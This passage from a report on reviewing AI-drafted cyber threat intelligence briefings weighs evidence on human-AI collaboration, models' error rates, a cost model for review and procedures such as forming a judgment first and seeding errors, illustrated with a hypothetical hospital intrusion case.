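The material could resemble the hospital case. Several articles would seem to support an attribution but would all repeat one report, and the analyst would have to find that report and state what it claimed. One fact that changed the recommendation would appear only in an appendix. The analyst would write a short briefing with a likelihood and a confidence level. Researchers would compare these with a range that experts had agreed on beforehand. Graders would not know which group had written each briefing. In a separate test, the analysts would review drafts with seeded errors, to see whether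 weaker writing came with better checking.

Senior analysts should take the tests too. If the seniors who review drafts fall below their own starting scores while those who still write do not, the reviewers are losing a skill. Juniors will probably all score higher after a year, but those who review drafts might still have learned less than they would have by writing, so the researchers would have to check whether that group improves more slowly.

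Someone would have to supervise the tests. In an early pilot of the programming study, 35 per cent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning.

The study would also need many analysts. It would need about 30 in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one among programmers, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. For an effect half that size, it would need about 115 in each group. Because most CTI teams are small, dozens of employers would have to take part. A single team can't run such a study, but it can test new analysts without AI before they work on their first AI draft, since it can't measure their starting skill a year later.

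## Does a human reviewer make the briefing better?

A reviewer tends to improve a briefing when she understands the subject better than the model does, and can make it worse when she doesn't. No study found so far has compared AI-written threat briefings before and after an analyst's review, so the evidence is indirect. For now it supports careful review, because models still make many errors on threat reports. It gives much less support to requiring someone to approve every draft, even when that person is tired or rushed.

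### The case for requiring review

The hospital draft treated a loader that anyone could buy as proof that Tin Lantern had carried out both intrusions. Models are prone to this mistake. In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) sorted models' failures into three main categories. In the first, models rely on superficial associations, such as treating Mimikatz, a widely used password-stealing tool, as evidence of a particular group. The other two arise when sources contradict one another and when a threat is unlike any the model has learned about. An experienced analyst knows that criminals share tools, so she can correct the first kind of error even in an unfamiliar case.

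She also knows things that no source contains. Suppose a contractor at the hospital group still uses a shared password for the gateway. Even a better model couldn't include that in the draft unless somebody had told it. Analysts in the university SOC used such local knowledge to overrule drafts. Local knowledge will therefore remain a reason for human review through many model improvements, even as the argument from model errors weakens.

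Somebody must also answer for the judgment. If the head of IT takes the gateway offline and the hospitals have to cancel appointments, she will want to know why the team advised it. An analyst who has weighed Corvane's evidence can explain the judgment, and can withdraw it if new evidence contradicts it. This is a reason to have a person review the draft even where review removes few errors, but only if that person understands the judgment. An analyst who skimmed the draft could be blamed for the advice but couldn't explain it any better than the draft does.

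### The case against

The opposing case is strongest if models make fewer errors than their reviewers, at least late in a long shift. This is plausible for some parts of the work. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of the field, contrasts two results. In one, GPT-4o, since superseded, outscored human experts on structured security knowledge. In the other, from Chen and colleagues' benchmark, no model produced an acceptable draft on complex attribution. A model may therefore be more accurate than its reviewer on facts but worse at drawing conclusions from them.

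A model's draft can also include facts that the reviewer missed. Chen and colleagues report that their system's draft included the fact that many MikroTik devices, a brand of network equipment, came with a built-in administrator account and a blank password, which attackers had exploited. The expert reviewing the draft had read several articles without finding this, and so learned it from the draft. A reviewer who distrusted the draft might have deleted it.

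Edits can introduce errors too. Suppose a draft correctly says that the second clinic had already patched its gateway. A tired analyst who remembers only the government advisory might change it to say that neither clinic had. People also make factual mistakes in ordinary writing, including in a few of the human-written summaries at Google.

A nominal review can do harm even if it leaves the draft unchanged. A head of IT who might phone the second clinic before acting on a draft she knows nobody has checked may skip that call if the same text has an analyst's name on it.

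### What happens when people and AI work together

To judge a review rule, researchers need to compare reviewed drafts with the same drafts released unreviewed. Many experiments instead compare people with AI help to people without it, which can't show whether the person improved on the AI's work.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared them using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Part of the shortfall may be statistical, because picking the higher of two noisy scores tends to overstate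 how good the better performer is.

The average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). This difference matters for review because in more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, much as a reviewer does.

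One set of experiments shows the contrast clearly:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in images | 73% right | 81% right | 90% right |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% right | 55% right | 69% right |

The AI was wrong in 27 per cent of cases in both tasks, so its error rate alone did not determine whether people helped. People must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors in the bird task. In the hotel review task, they must have changed at least four of every 73 correct answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. That is plausible, though tasks that suit people may also differ from other tasks in other ways.

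Both situations can arise in one briefing. When the hospital analyst judges whether a shared tool supports an attribution, she is probably like the people identifying birds. When she checks a long list of file fingerprints by eye, she may be closer to the people reading hotel reviews.

The kind of task also mattered. When people chose among fixed options, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, combinations did slightly better (g = 0.19). Chance could explain the gain on creative tasks, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between the two kinds of task. A briefing involves both, because the analyst decides who attacked the clinics and then writes up the decision.

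Generative AI has evidently not removed the shortfall by itself, despite the hopes raised by the finding on creative tasks. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update by the same three researchers, covers only generative systems and includes 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most of the experiments did not measure the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments.

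In the update, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. This finding is exploratory because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments could have differed in other ways. Results also varied so much between experiments that neither analysis can predict the effect of review in a particular CTI team.

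AI agents chose the papers for the update and extracted the figures, and the researchers audited only a sample of 30 papers at each stage. A model from another company checked the figures from 30 papers and found no errors, but the researchers acknowledge that different models may make the same mistakes. The update therefore deserves some caution, although its main result matches the earlier analysis.

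### How often do models get threat reports wrong?

Researchers have measured in some detail how often models make errors on threat reports. They have mostly not given analysts the same tests, so the results do not show whether a reviewer would do better.

Some of the errors concern basic facts. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 350 reports averaging about 3,000 words, whereas earlier studies with higher scores had used sentences or short paragraphs. Between 87 and 89 per cent of the groups the models named as responsible were correct. The models did worse on how the attackers got in, which is the detail the hospital's patching decision depends on. Between 53 and 68 per cent of the entry methods they listed were correct, and they missed 17 to 26 per cent of the methods they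 should have found.

Mezzi and colleagues attribute such errors to the irrelevant material in real reports, which often mention other groups and earlier attacks. They also found that GPT-4o's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. The two differed by an average of 13 to 28 percentage points, depending on the type of fact. A reviewer who checked only the facts the model was unsure about would therefore miss some errors.

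All three models have since been superseded, and some of the results are less damning than the title suggests. When the researchers repeated the extraction ten times, average scores stayed within a two-point range, though individual answers could have changed more. They conclude that worked examples help the models little, but examples raised all three models' overall scores for identifying software flaws. The effect of further training is harder to judge because the main results show GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 with identical scores on every type of fact after training, which suggests a copying error.

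Attribution remained difficult for the next generation of models. Meng and colleagues tested several, including the general-purpose models GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, which newer versions have since replaced. GPT-5 was right 89 per cent of the time when it linked activity to a known group, but 71 per cent when it attributed a campaign. The best specialised security model scored 70 per cent on campaigns. The researchers adapted some tasks from multiple-choice questions, so a real case with incomplete evidence could be harder.

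In a common test, models match an attacker's behaviour to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, only 28 per cent of the techniques listed by GPT-4o and 35 per cent of those listed by o3-mini were correct. Both models have since been superseded. *A SoK for SoCs* reports much higher scores for three 2026 models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 reached 0.71 to 0.72 on the F1 measure, which combines the share of answers that are correct with the share of correct answers found and has a maximum of 1. However, these models worked from records of malware running in a test environment. In *MEVINCE*, She, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 610 published malware reports. Their purpose-built system outperformed 11 alternatives but scored only 0.31.

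These tests used different material and answer keys, so the scores don't show a trend. They do suggest that published reports, which the hospital analyst works from, are still hard for AI systems. In an example from She and colleagues, an older system concluded that a malicious program had arrived in an email attachment, although the report stated that nobody knew how it had arrived. A reviewer who opened the report could easily correct that error.

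Omissions would be harder to correct. In *A SoK for SoCs*, the same three models from 2026 also searched the malware records for indicators, which are traces such as file names and network addresses that other defenders can look for. The models found only 25 to 31 per cent of the indicators. A record contained about 33 on average, and a model returned about ten, of which 51 to 78 per cent were correct. In another test, the models turned analysts' findings into a standard file for sharing. They included between 48 and 73 links between items, although only 38 links were correct.

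The researchers conclude that an analyst must review every step. Their results show why a team would want that review, but the researchers didn't test whether an analyst would catch the errors. A reviewer who receives ten plausible indicators might never look for the other 23. Newer models have come out since all three, and no test found so far covers the newest models on a whole briefing.

Two results come closer to measuring what human reviewers add, but neither measures it directly. Chen and colleagues write that their Threat Research Agent, which analysts review, improved the precision of indicators by 26 percentage points, but their table shows gains of about two to five points. The table also compares models with and without the whole system, so it does not isolate the effect of analysts' corrections. At Google, editing probably improved the AI drafts. Raters preferred the edited versions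 to human-written summaries 77 per cent of the time, but different people had judged the unedited versions.

### When does review pay?

Review does more good than harm when the errors it removes outweigh the errors and delay it adds:

e × h > (1 − e) × i + d

Here e is the share of drafts that contain a serious error, and h is the share of those flawed drafts that the reviewer puts right. The share of sound drafts into which she introduces a serious error is i. The last term, d, is the harm done by the time and delay of one review, measured in released errors. If 100 reviews cause as much harm through delay as one released error, d is 0.01. The two sides are equal when:

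e = (i + d) ÷ (h + i)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ordinary reviewer corrects 50 per cent of the flawed drafts, spoils 2 per cent of the sound ones and has a d of 0.01. Review is worthwhile if more than 5.8 per cent of drafts are flawed. For a tired reviewer who corrects only 20 per cent of the flawed drafts but is otherwise the same, that threshold rises to 13.6 per cent. For a careful reviewer who corrects 80 per cent and spoils 0.5 per cent, but takes twice as long (a d of 0.02), it is 3.1 per cent.

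The table gives the results for 100 drafts. The last three columns show the errors avoided, after a deduction for delay.

| Flawed drafts | Ordinary reviewer removes | Ordinary reviewer adds | Net gain, ordinary | Net gain, tired | Net gain, careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20.0 | 1.2 | +17.8 | +5.8 | +29.7 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 1.6 | +7.4 | +1.4 | +13.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.8 | +2.2 | −0.8 | +5.6 |
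| 5 | 2.5 | 1.9 | −0.4 | −1.9 | +1.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 | −2.6 | −0.9 |

When 40 per cent of drafts are flawed, even the tired reviewer helps. When only 2 per cent are flawed, all three reviewers do more harm than good. The careful reviewer still removes more errors than she adds, but the delay outweighs that benefit. If a mistake could shut down a hospital, her review would be worth the delay. The ordinary reviewer would add more errors than she removed even if her review took no time.

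Reviewers can become less vigilant when errors are rare, so the same person may move from the "ordinary" column to the "tired" column as the model improves. At 10 flawed drafts in 100, that would turn a gain of 2.2 into a loss of 0.8.

Getting errors into only 2 per cent of drafts is also harder for a model than it may sound. If a draft makes 25 claims and each has a 98 per cent chance of being right, about 40 per cent of drafts will contain at least one error. To bring that down to 2 per cent, the model could get only about one claim in 1,240 wrong. These figures assume that errors are independent and all serious. In practice, errors may cluster in the worst drafts and many will be minor, so fewer drafts would be seriously flawed.

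The models' scores on entry methods, attribution and attack techniques are far below that level of accuracy. Briefings also contain many easier claims, so these scores can't be converted into a share of flawed drafts. Still, a draft that has to explain who attacked the clinics and how probably belongs near the top of the table, where review is worthwhile even if the reviewer is mediocre. A routine notice that copies a few version numbers from an advisory may belong near the bottom.

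The calculation leaves out accountability, which may justify involving a person at any error rate. It also assumes that readers treat reviewed and unreviewed briefings alike. If readers trust approved briefings more and check them less, each remaining error may do more damage. Suppose that 20 drafts in 100 are flawed. The ordinary reviewer leaves 11.6 errors, and an increase of about 64 per cent in the harm per error would cancel the benefit of the review. The tired reviewer leaves 17.6 errors, and an increase of only 8 per cent would cancel the benefit. No study found so far has measured how much an analyst's approval changes what readers of threat briefings check for themselves.

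## Which review procedures keep the analyst's judgment real?

Two kinds of procedure have the best experimental support: having analysts commit to a view before they see the AI draft, and putting the evidence beside each claim so that they can check it quickly. The results are mixed, and they come from online workers, patients and office staff, so a CTI team has to judge how well they apply to threat briefings. The case for second readers, named approvers, seeded errors, audits and unaided writing is more indirect and rests mainly on what is known about how review fails.

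### Setting the depth of review

A team can decide how much review a briefing needs when the request arrives, before seeing a draft. Otherwise analysts skip whichever checks they can't finish before the deadline. Few analysts will work out the expected loss from every claim, as the checking rule requires, but a team can agree on a few levels of review in advance. For a routine notice that lists software versions, one person might compare the list with the vendor's advisory. A briefing that names an attacker, or advises a hospital to take equipment offline, would go through every step below.

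Choosing a level of review takes a few minutes, and the main risk is choosing the wrong one. The team lead should base the choice on the decision the reader has to make, because a draft can make a weak attribution sound routine. Any draft that turns out to name an attacker should move to the highest level automatically.

CyberAlly, an AI assistant for SOC analysts, is a published example of graded review. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CyberAlly*, describe how it works in exercises where one team attacks the systems of a simulated shipping port and another defends them. For each suspicious alert, CyberAlly posts a summary, recommended actions and its reasons in the defenders' chat channel. A person then decides whether to open a ticket.

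*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) grades an AI assistant's independence from 0 (manual) to 4 (fully autonomous). The assistant, CyberAlly, started at level 1, with analysts verifying everything it suggested. It moved to level 2, where major actions needed approval, and then to a conditional level 3 for low-risk tasks. The researchers report that false alarms fell from 70 to 35 per cent and that investigations took one hour instead of three. They also write that increasing independence gradually minimised the risk of automation bias, but their performance figures cover speed, ticketing and false alarms, which can't show how often analysts accepted a wrong suggestion.

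CyberAlly gained independence partly because analysts came to trust it. One SOC manager feared a similar drift, but here the team planned it. It is safer to skip a check because a mistake would do little harm than because the tool has performed well so far, since success at sorting phishing emails is weak evidence of skill at attribution. CyberAlly also discards alerts it classifies as benign before analysts see them, so reviewing its suggestions more carefully would not reveal an attack it had wrongly discarded.

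### Forming a view before seeing the draft

The system can protect the analyst from anchoring by withholding the draft until she has read the main sources and recorded her own judgment. At the hospital group, four lines would be enough: who probably attacked the clinics, how they got in, how sure she is, and what the head of IT should do.

The analyst should record the likelihood as a number as well as in words. Van Gerwen and colleagues summarise research in which people interpreted terms such as "likely" differently even when given definitions. Numbers, alone or combined with words, worked better for estimating probabilities. Less experienced analysts were overconfident when they used numbers, so a colleague should question a junior analyst's "90 per cent".

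Cognitive forcing functions are designs that interrupt a quick decision and make the person think. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, participants either answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it.

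When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, participants followed it 64 per cent of the time with the ordinary designs and 48 per cent with the forcing designs. They chose the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time with the ordinary designs and 27 per cent with the forcing designs. People working without AI got the same questions right 49 per cent of the time, so the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice.

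The benefit was less clear for the full decision, which included the replacement. Participants copied the AI's wrong answer in 30 per cent of cases with the ordinary designs and 26 per cent with the forcing designs, a difference that chance could explain. Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, participants did about equally well with both kinds of design. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment therefore supports making people pause, but it doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. A 30-second wait would be of little use to the hospital analyst, though, because she could not read Corvane's report in that time.

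Participants rated forcing functions, which have a reputation for being disliked, as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64), but the differences in how much they trusted or wanted to use the system could be due to chance. A team shouldn't choose a procedure by popularity, because participants who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

A test with written answers had less encouraging results. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), 34 staff at a multinational company answered eight questions on topics such as leave and health insurance. They had a reference document and an AI draft for each question, and half the drafts made claims that the document did not support. The researchers assigned each person one of three aids for half the tasks: writing an answer before seeing the draft, reading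 the document first, or seeing related passages highlighted.

None of the aids significantly reduced how much false drafts lowered the quality of the final answers. One participant first wrote that they did not have the information, but writing this down gave them no reason to defend it, and after seeing the AI's unsupported answer they submitted a reworded version of it.

The experiment had little chance of finding a benefit, however. Staff used text from the false drafts in only about 13 per cent of cases, compared with 92 per cent for the sound ones, so there was little over-reliance to prevent. Only about 11 people tried each aid. The drafts came from Flan-T5, a much older model whose mistakes may have been easier to spot than those of a current model.

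On tasks where the aids were switched off, staff in the writing-first group used the AI's text 61 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent in the highlighting group. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give language models, cites this experiment as evidence that forcing functions may worsen automation bias. The result supports that claim only weakly, because chance could explain the difference (p = 0.09) and the percentages include sound drafts, which people were right to use.

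Writing a judgment before reading the AI draft seems worthwhile for important briefings. This fits the essay experiment by Zhi and colleagues, in which people with enough time wrote better when they began without the chatbot. Most of the extra time goes to reading sources, which a reviewer would have to do for a thorough check anyway. But the judgment will only help if an analyst who abandons it has to explain why.

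### Linking each claim to its evidence

If each claim in a draft links to the passage that supports it, the analyst can check the claim without searching a long report. Seeing the evidence also makes fluent prose less persuasive.

SC Media recommends four records for AI-written intelligence, based on Directive 203 rather than a trial. Each judgment should carry its source and a grade for that source's reliability. Each confidence level should come with its basis, including the most important gap in the evidence. The text should mark which statements the model retrieved and which it inferred. The fourth record is a log of alternative explanations, which SC Media leaves to the team's evaluation programme because a reader can't tell whether the analyst considered the right alternatives or weighed them honestly.

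Experimental evidence supports the links themselves. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) built a display that places an AI summary beside its source and highlights the matching source passage when a reader points at a phrase in the summary. Twenty people, most of them from a hospital's patient and family council, used it to answer questions about medical notes. When the summary contained an error, they answered 12.5 per cent of the questions correctly without the links and 70 per cent with them. If everyone answered all the questions, that is 5 of 40 answers compared with 28 of 40.

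This is a large effect, but the notes were short and the researchers had chosen questions whose answers depended on the error. Linking is harder when the evidence is spread across a long report and its appendix. Medical experts also examined 159 of the links and found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong.

The same display might also help analysts catch omissions. A reader can hold down a key to highlight every source passage the summary draws on, which leaves the omitted material unhighlighted. In the hospital case, Corvane's sentence about the stolen password would be unhighlighted. The analyst would still have to notice that it mattered, and a summary always leaves out most of a long report, so a team could use this view only for the sections about how the attackers got in.

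*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that people rely on an AI when checking it takes more effort than it seems worth, which would explain why some forms of evidence help more than others. In the first experiment, 340 online participants looked for the exit from a maze with help from an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Highlighting the AI's route had no clear effect on over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones, which took the most effort to solve.

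Participants also followed wrong advice more often when the AI gave its route in words ("left, up, right") than when it drew the route on the maze. The written directions were no better than no explanation. In a small follow-up with 15 people, the drawn route turned blue where it passed through a wall, and none of them followed the AI's wrong answers.

In these experiments, every wrong answer came with a route that visibly broke the rules. A language model's reasons for blaming Tin Lantern might contain no such visible mistake. If the model wrote that the loader, the timing and the choice of victims all point to the group, the draft would be more persuasive but no easier for the analyst to test. Corvane's sentence about the forum sale would be much more useful because it directly undermines the attribution.

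Explanations may even increase over-reliance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier findings that people can take an explanation as a sign of competence and become more confident in the system. *Who Does What?* also warns that using language models to explain decisions may increase automation bias. Ghosh and colleagues cite Buçinca's experiment among their sources, but it can't establish that explanations increase over-reliance, because every AI design it reported included one. The maze experiments suggest that the effect depends on how easily the explanation exposes an error. A team should therefore ask the model for passages, including ones that contradict its conclusion, and treat its reasons as more text to check.

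### Questioning the draft before accepting it

A prompt can also come after the draft but before the analyst accepts it. Ghosh and colleagues tested two such prompts with 214 online participants, who reviewed plans and drafts written by GPT-4o for tasks such as summarising a news article or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps) that carried over into the draft. One group was asked what the AI had assumed at some step of its plan, and another was asked what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group got both prompts and a fourth got neither.

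People who had to name an assumption accepted the fewest flawed drafts. According to the paper's abstract, this prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance", but the improvement was statistically significant only when compared with the "what if" prompt. The difference from having no prompt could be due to chance.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, seems to contradict the first. People who named assumptions had less than half the odds of giving accurate feedback that people without a prompt had. But the order of all four groups is exactly the reverse of the raw results. The order of the tasks is also reversed, so drafts with errors now seem easier to judge than sound ones. The analysis may have modeled the odds of inaccurate feedback by mistake, which would explain the reversal and mean that the results support the assumption prompt. Until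 someone resolves the contradiction, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

The prompt is still worth trying, since participants did not report a significantly higher mental workload with it. They considered the "what if" prompt more helpful, although it did worse, which is another reason not to choose procedures by asking reviewers what they like. For the Tin Lantern sentence, the analyst would ask what has to be true for the attribution to hold. One answer is that nobody else uses the loader, and the forum sale makes that unlikely.

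### A second reader and a named analyst

A second reader usually starts with the finished briefing, which anchors her on the first analyst's conclusion, just as the draft may have anchored the first analyst. To check the conclusion independently, she has to read the main sources and write down her own answer before reading the briefing. This takes nearly as much reading time as the first review, so few teams could do this for every product.

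Writing before talking also helps bring out what only one reader knows. Van Gerwen and colleagues list "information-pooling bias" among the biases studied in security teams. This is the tendency of team members to share what most of them already know and leave out what only one of them knows. If only the second reader reached Corvane's appendix, a general discussion of Tin Lantern might never get to the stolen password, but her written note would include it.

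An analyst who works alone could exchange reviews with a partner organisation if able to share the sources. If not, the analyst should say in the briefing that only one person has reviewed it.

The analyst who weighed the evidence should sign the text. The cockpit study by Mosier and colleagues suggests that a signature alone may change little. A signature can also mislead readers. Van Gerwen and colleagues describe a "false sense of validation", in which people act on less complete information because they believe a human is in the loop.

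The analyst should therefore sign a statement of what they did, such as "I read Corvane's report in full and checked the attribution and the advice. I did not check the dates of the earlier attacks." The head of IT can then see what she might want to look into herself. The statement takes a few minutes to write, and it is harder to sign without doing the work than a box marked "approved".

Incentives may also need to change. Vasconcelos and colleagues offered participants either $0.01 or $0.50 for each maze they solved correctly, and the larger payment reduced over-reliance. The bonus in *Bias in the Loop* may have failed because only the most accurate tenth of participants received it, whereas the maze experiment paid for every correct answer. A manager could count errors caught as well as briefings released, without paying analysts for each error.

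### Seeded errors in everyday work

Teams can use seeded errors to measure how well analysts review drafts, both in experiments and in daily work. The team lead alters an occasional draft, records the change, and sees whether the reviewer catches it. This gives the team a catch rate and may also keep reviewers alert when real errors are rare.

The signal detection model shows how much alertness might matter. With 2 per cent of drafts flawed, analyst A would catch only about one flawed draft in 560. If the lead also seeded an error in every tenth draft, about 12 per cent of drafts would be flawed, and she would catch about 11 per cent of the flawed drafts. She would still miss most errors, but approving almost everything would no longer be her best strategy. Real reviewers may not adjust their suspicion as precisely as the model assumes.

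Catch rates also give a rough estimate of the real errors that remain:

errors remaining ≈ errors corrected × (1 − h) ÷ h

If reviewers catch half of the seeded errors (those planted in drafts to test them) and correct 12 real errors in three months, about 12 other real errors probably went out. If they catch 30 per cent of the seeded errors, the estimate rises to 28.

The formula works only if seeded errors are as hard to find as real ones. If a lead plants only misspelt names, the catch rate will overstate how well analysts find real errors. Seeded errors are better when they resemble those the team has already found in its own drafts, such as treating the use of a tool as proof of who was responsible or leaving out a fact that changes the advice.

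Catch rates based on only a few seeded errors are also imprecise. If one analyst catches five of ten seeded errors in a year, her true catch rate could plausibly be between 19 and 81 per cent. If a team pools its results and catches 20 of 40, the range narrows to between 34 and 66 per cent. The pooled results can therefore help assess the team's procedure, but individual results are too uncertain to rank its members.

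Each seeded error might take the lead 20 minutes to prepare, and the reviewer will spend time correcting it. The greater risk is that the error reaches a reader, so the release system should hold every seeded draft until the lead has confirmed that the error is gone. Analysts should know in advance that the team uses such tests.

### Auditing what the team released

To find unnoticed errors, an auditor can choose released briefings at random, read the sources without looking at the AI draft, and answer the original question again. Banstola and colleagues suggested a similar check for the university SOC.

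Directive 203 requires US intelligence agencies to run a product evaluation programme. SC Media argues that such a programme works only if evaluators can ask how the producer met each standard, so an audit of AI-written briefings needs the records made during review. A private-sector team could score a few briefings a month on the four tradecraft standards that matter most for AI drafts.

A clean audit proves less than managers may expect. If an auditor finds no serious errors in n randomly chosen briefings, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95 per cent confidence. After 30 clean briefings, the rate could still be nearly 10 per cent. At an hour per briefing, that audit would take 30 hours. Small teams will learn more from the kinds of error an audit finds than from the error rate.

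Logs can help an auditor decide where else to look. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study of 77 people who worked with a language model that had been given plausible false information. Those who relied on it too much often pasted whole paragraphs and skipped reading the task at the start, while those who relied on it less read the task carefully. Pasting is an imperfect sign of overreliance, though, because in the experiment with company staff, the person who reworded the AI's false answer had never used the copy button.

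A similarity score such as ROUGE measures how much wording a text shares with a reference text. It could help automate the audit of a notice about a well-known software flaw, because the vendor's instructions can serve as the reference, but it tests truth no better than edit distance does. A new attribution has no reference text. Teiss, in *How large language models are reshaping cyber-threat intelligence*, suggests tracking how often AI output needs correction and how much review it takes. Those figures help with staffing but, like draft reuse, they can't show how carefully analysts review.

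### Unaided writing for junior analysts

A team can schedule some briefings for a junior analyst to write from sources alone, since reviewing AI drafts may not give him that practice. Afterwards, he can compare his version with an AI draft and go through both with a senior analyst.

Support for this comes mainly from studies in other fields, such as Shen and Tamkin's programming experiment. There is slight evidence from threat intelligence that work with AI can be arranged so that people learn. Mohsin and colleagues describe a project by Cohen and others in which two analysts and an AI system classified messages from hacker forums and learned from each other. Classification accuracy and the analysts' understanding of the threats both improved, but two analysts are too few to support a general claim.

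Suppose, using invented numbers, that a junior analyst handles ten briefings a month and writes two of them without AI. Each of those takes four hours instead of the hour and a half it would take with an AI draft, so the practice adds five hours a month, plus the senior analyst's time for feedback. Managers are likely to cancel it when the team is busy, so it needs a fixed place in the schedule. It should also use real requests where possible, with deadlines that leave time for a rewrite.

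### The hospital briefing, step by step

The head of IT's question about the gateway needs the full procedure because she may take equipment offline in several hospitals. The model can write its draft immediately, but the system keeps the draft hidden. The times below are invented, but one can be compared with a measured figure.

| Step | Who | Minutes | Record kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the depth of review | Team lead | 3 | The decision at stake and the reason for a full review |
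| Read the sources | Analyst | 40 | Which sources she opened and how far she read |
| Write a judgment | Analyst | 7 | A locked note with the time, likelihood, confidence and advice |
| Open the draft and compare | Analyst | 5 | Differences between the note and the draft |
| Check each claim | Analyst | 20 | A table of claims and passages |
| Name the main assumptions | Analyst | 3 | One sentence for each main judgment |
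| Rewrite | Analyst | 15 | The AI draft and the final text |
| Read the sources, then the briefing | Colleague | 35 | The colleague's own judgment and any objections |
| Sign and release | Analyst, then team lead | 5 | Names, and the checks made and skipped |

Before she opens the draft, the analyst writes down her own estimate that there is a 50 per cent chance Tin Lantern carried out both intrusions, with low confidence. She also notes that the first clinic was entered through the gateway and the second with a stolen password, and she recommends patching and resetting passwords. She then reads "high confidence" in the draft and finds no mention of a password, so she can see two disagreements at once. To adopt the draft's view on either point, she has to write down the evidence that changed her mind.

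She then goes through the draft claim by claim:

| Claim in the draft | What the sources say | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tin Lantern carried out both intrusions (high confidence) | Corvane had seen the loader in earlier Tin Lantern attacks, but it has been on sale since the spring | Changed to "roughly even chance", with low confidence explained in a separate sentence |
| Tin Lantern is likely to attack other hospital operators | No passage supports this | Deleted |
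| Patching will close the route the attackers used | The second clinic had already patched, and the intruders used a stolen password | Changed to patching and resetting passwords |
| List of affected software versions | Matches the government advisory | Kept |

Someone who has just read the sources could plausibly finish these checks in twenty minutes. In *Traceable Text*, medical experts typically took 10 to 25 minutes to validate an AI summary of about 150 words, along with its links, against a source of about 300 words.

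While the analyst works, a colleague spends 25 minutes reading Corvane's report and writing her own answer, then ten minutes reading the briefing. She puts the chance that Tin Lantern carried out both attacks at 40 per cent and asks why the analyst chose 50. They find that the analyst had given some weight to the group's earlier attacks on clinics, so they add that reason to the text. They also note the disagreement for the auditor.

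The steps take 133 minutes of staff time, but the briefing can go out after about 108 because the colleague's first reading overlaps with the analyst's work. Auditing one briefing in ten for an hour each, and seeding an error in one draft in ten at 20 minutes each, adds an average of eight minutes per briefing. With these checks included, eight briefings a day would take nearly 19 hours of staff time, so most teams would have to reserve the full procedure for the few that could do serious harm. A routine notice might need only the check of software versions and a signature.

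Four of the steps, which take 43 minutes in total, are needed only because there is an AI draft: comparing it with the note, checking its claims, naming its assumptions and rewriting it. The analyst already has her judgment and evidence before she starts them, and the hospital briefing is only a few sentences long. If she could write and check the briefing herself in less than 43 minutes, the team would save time by not opening the draft.
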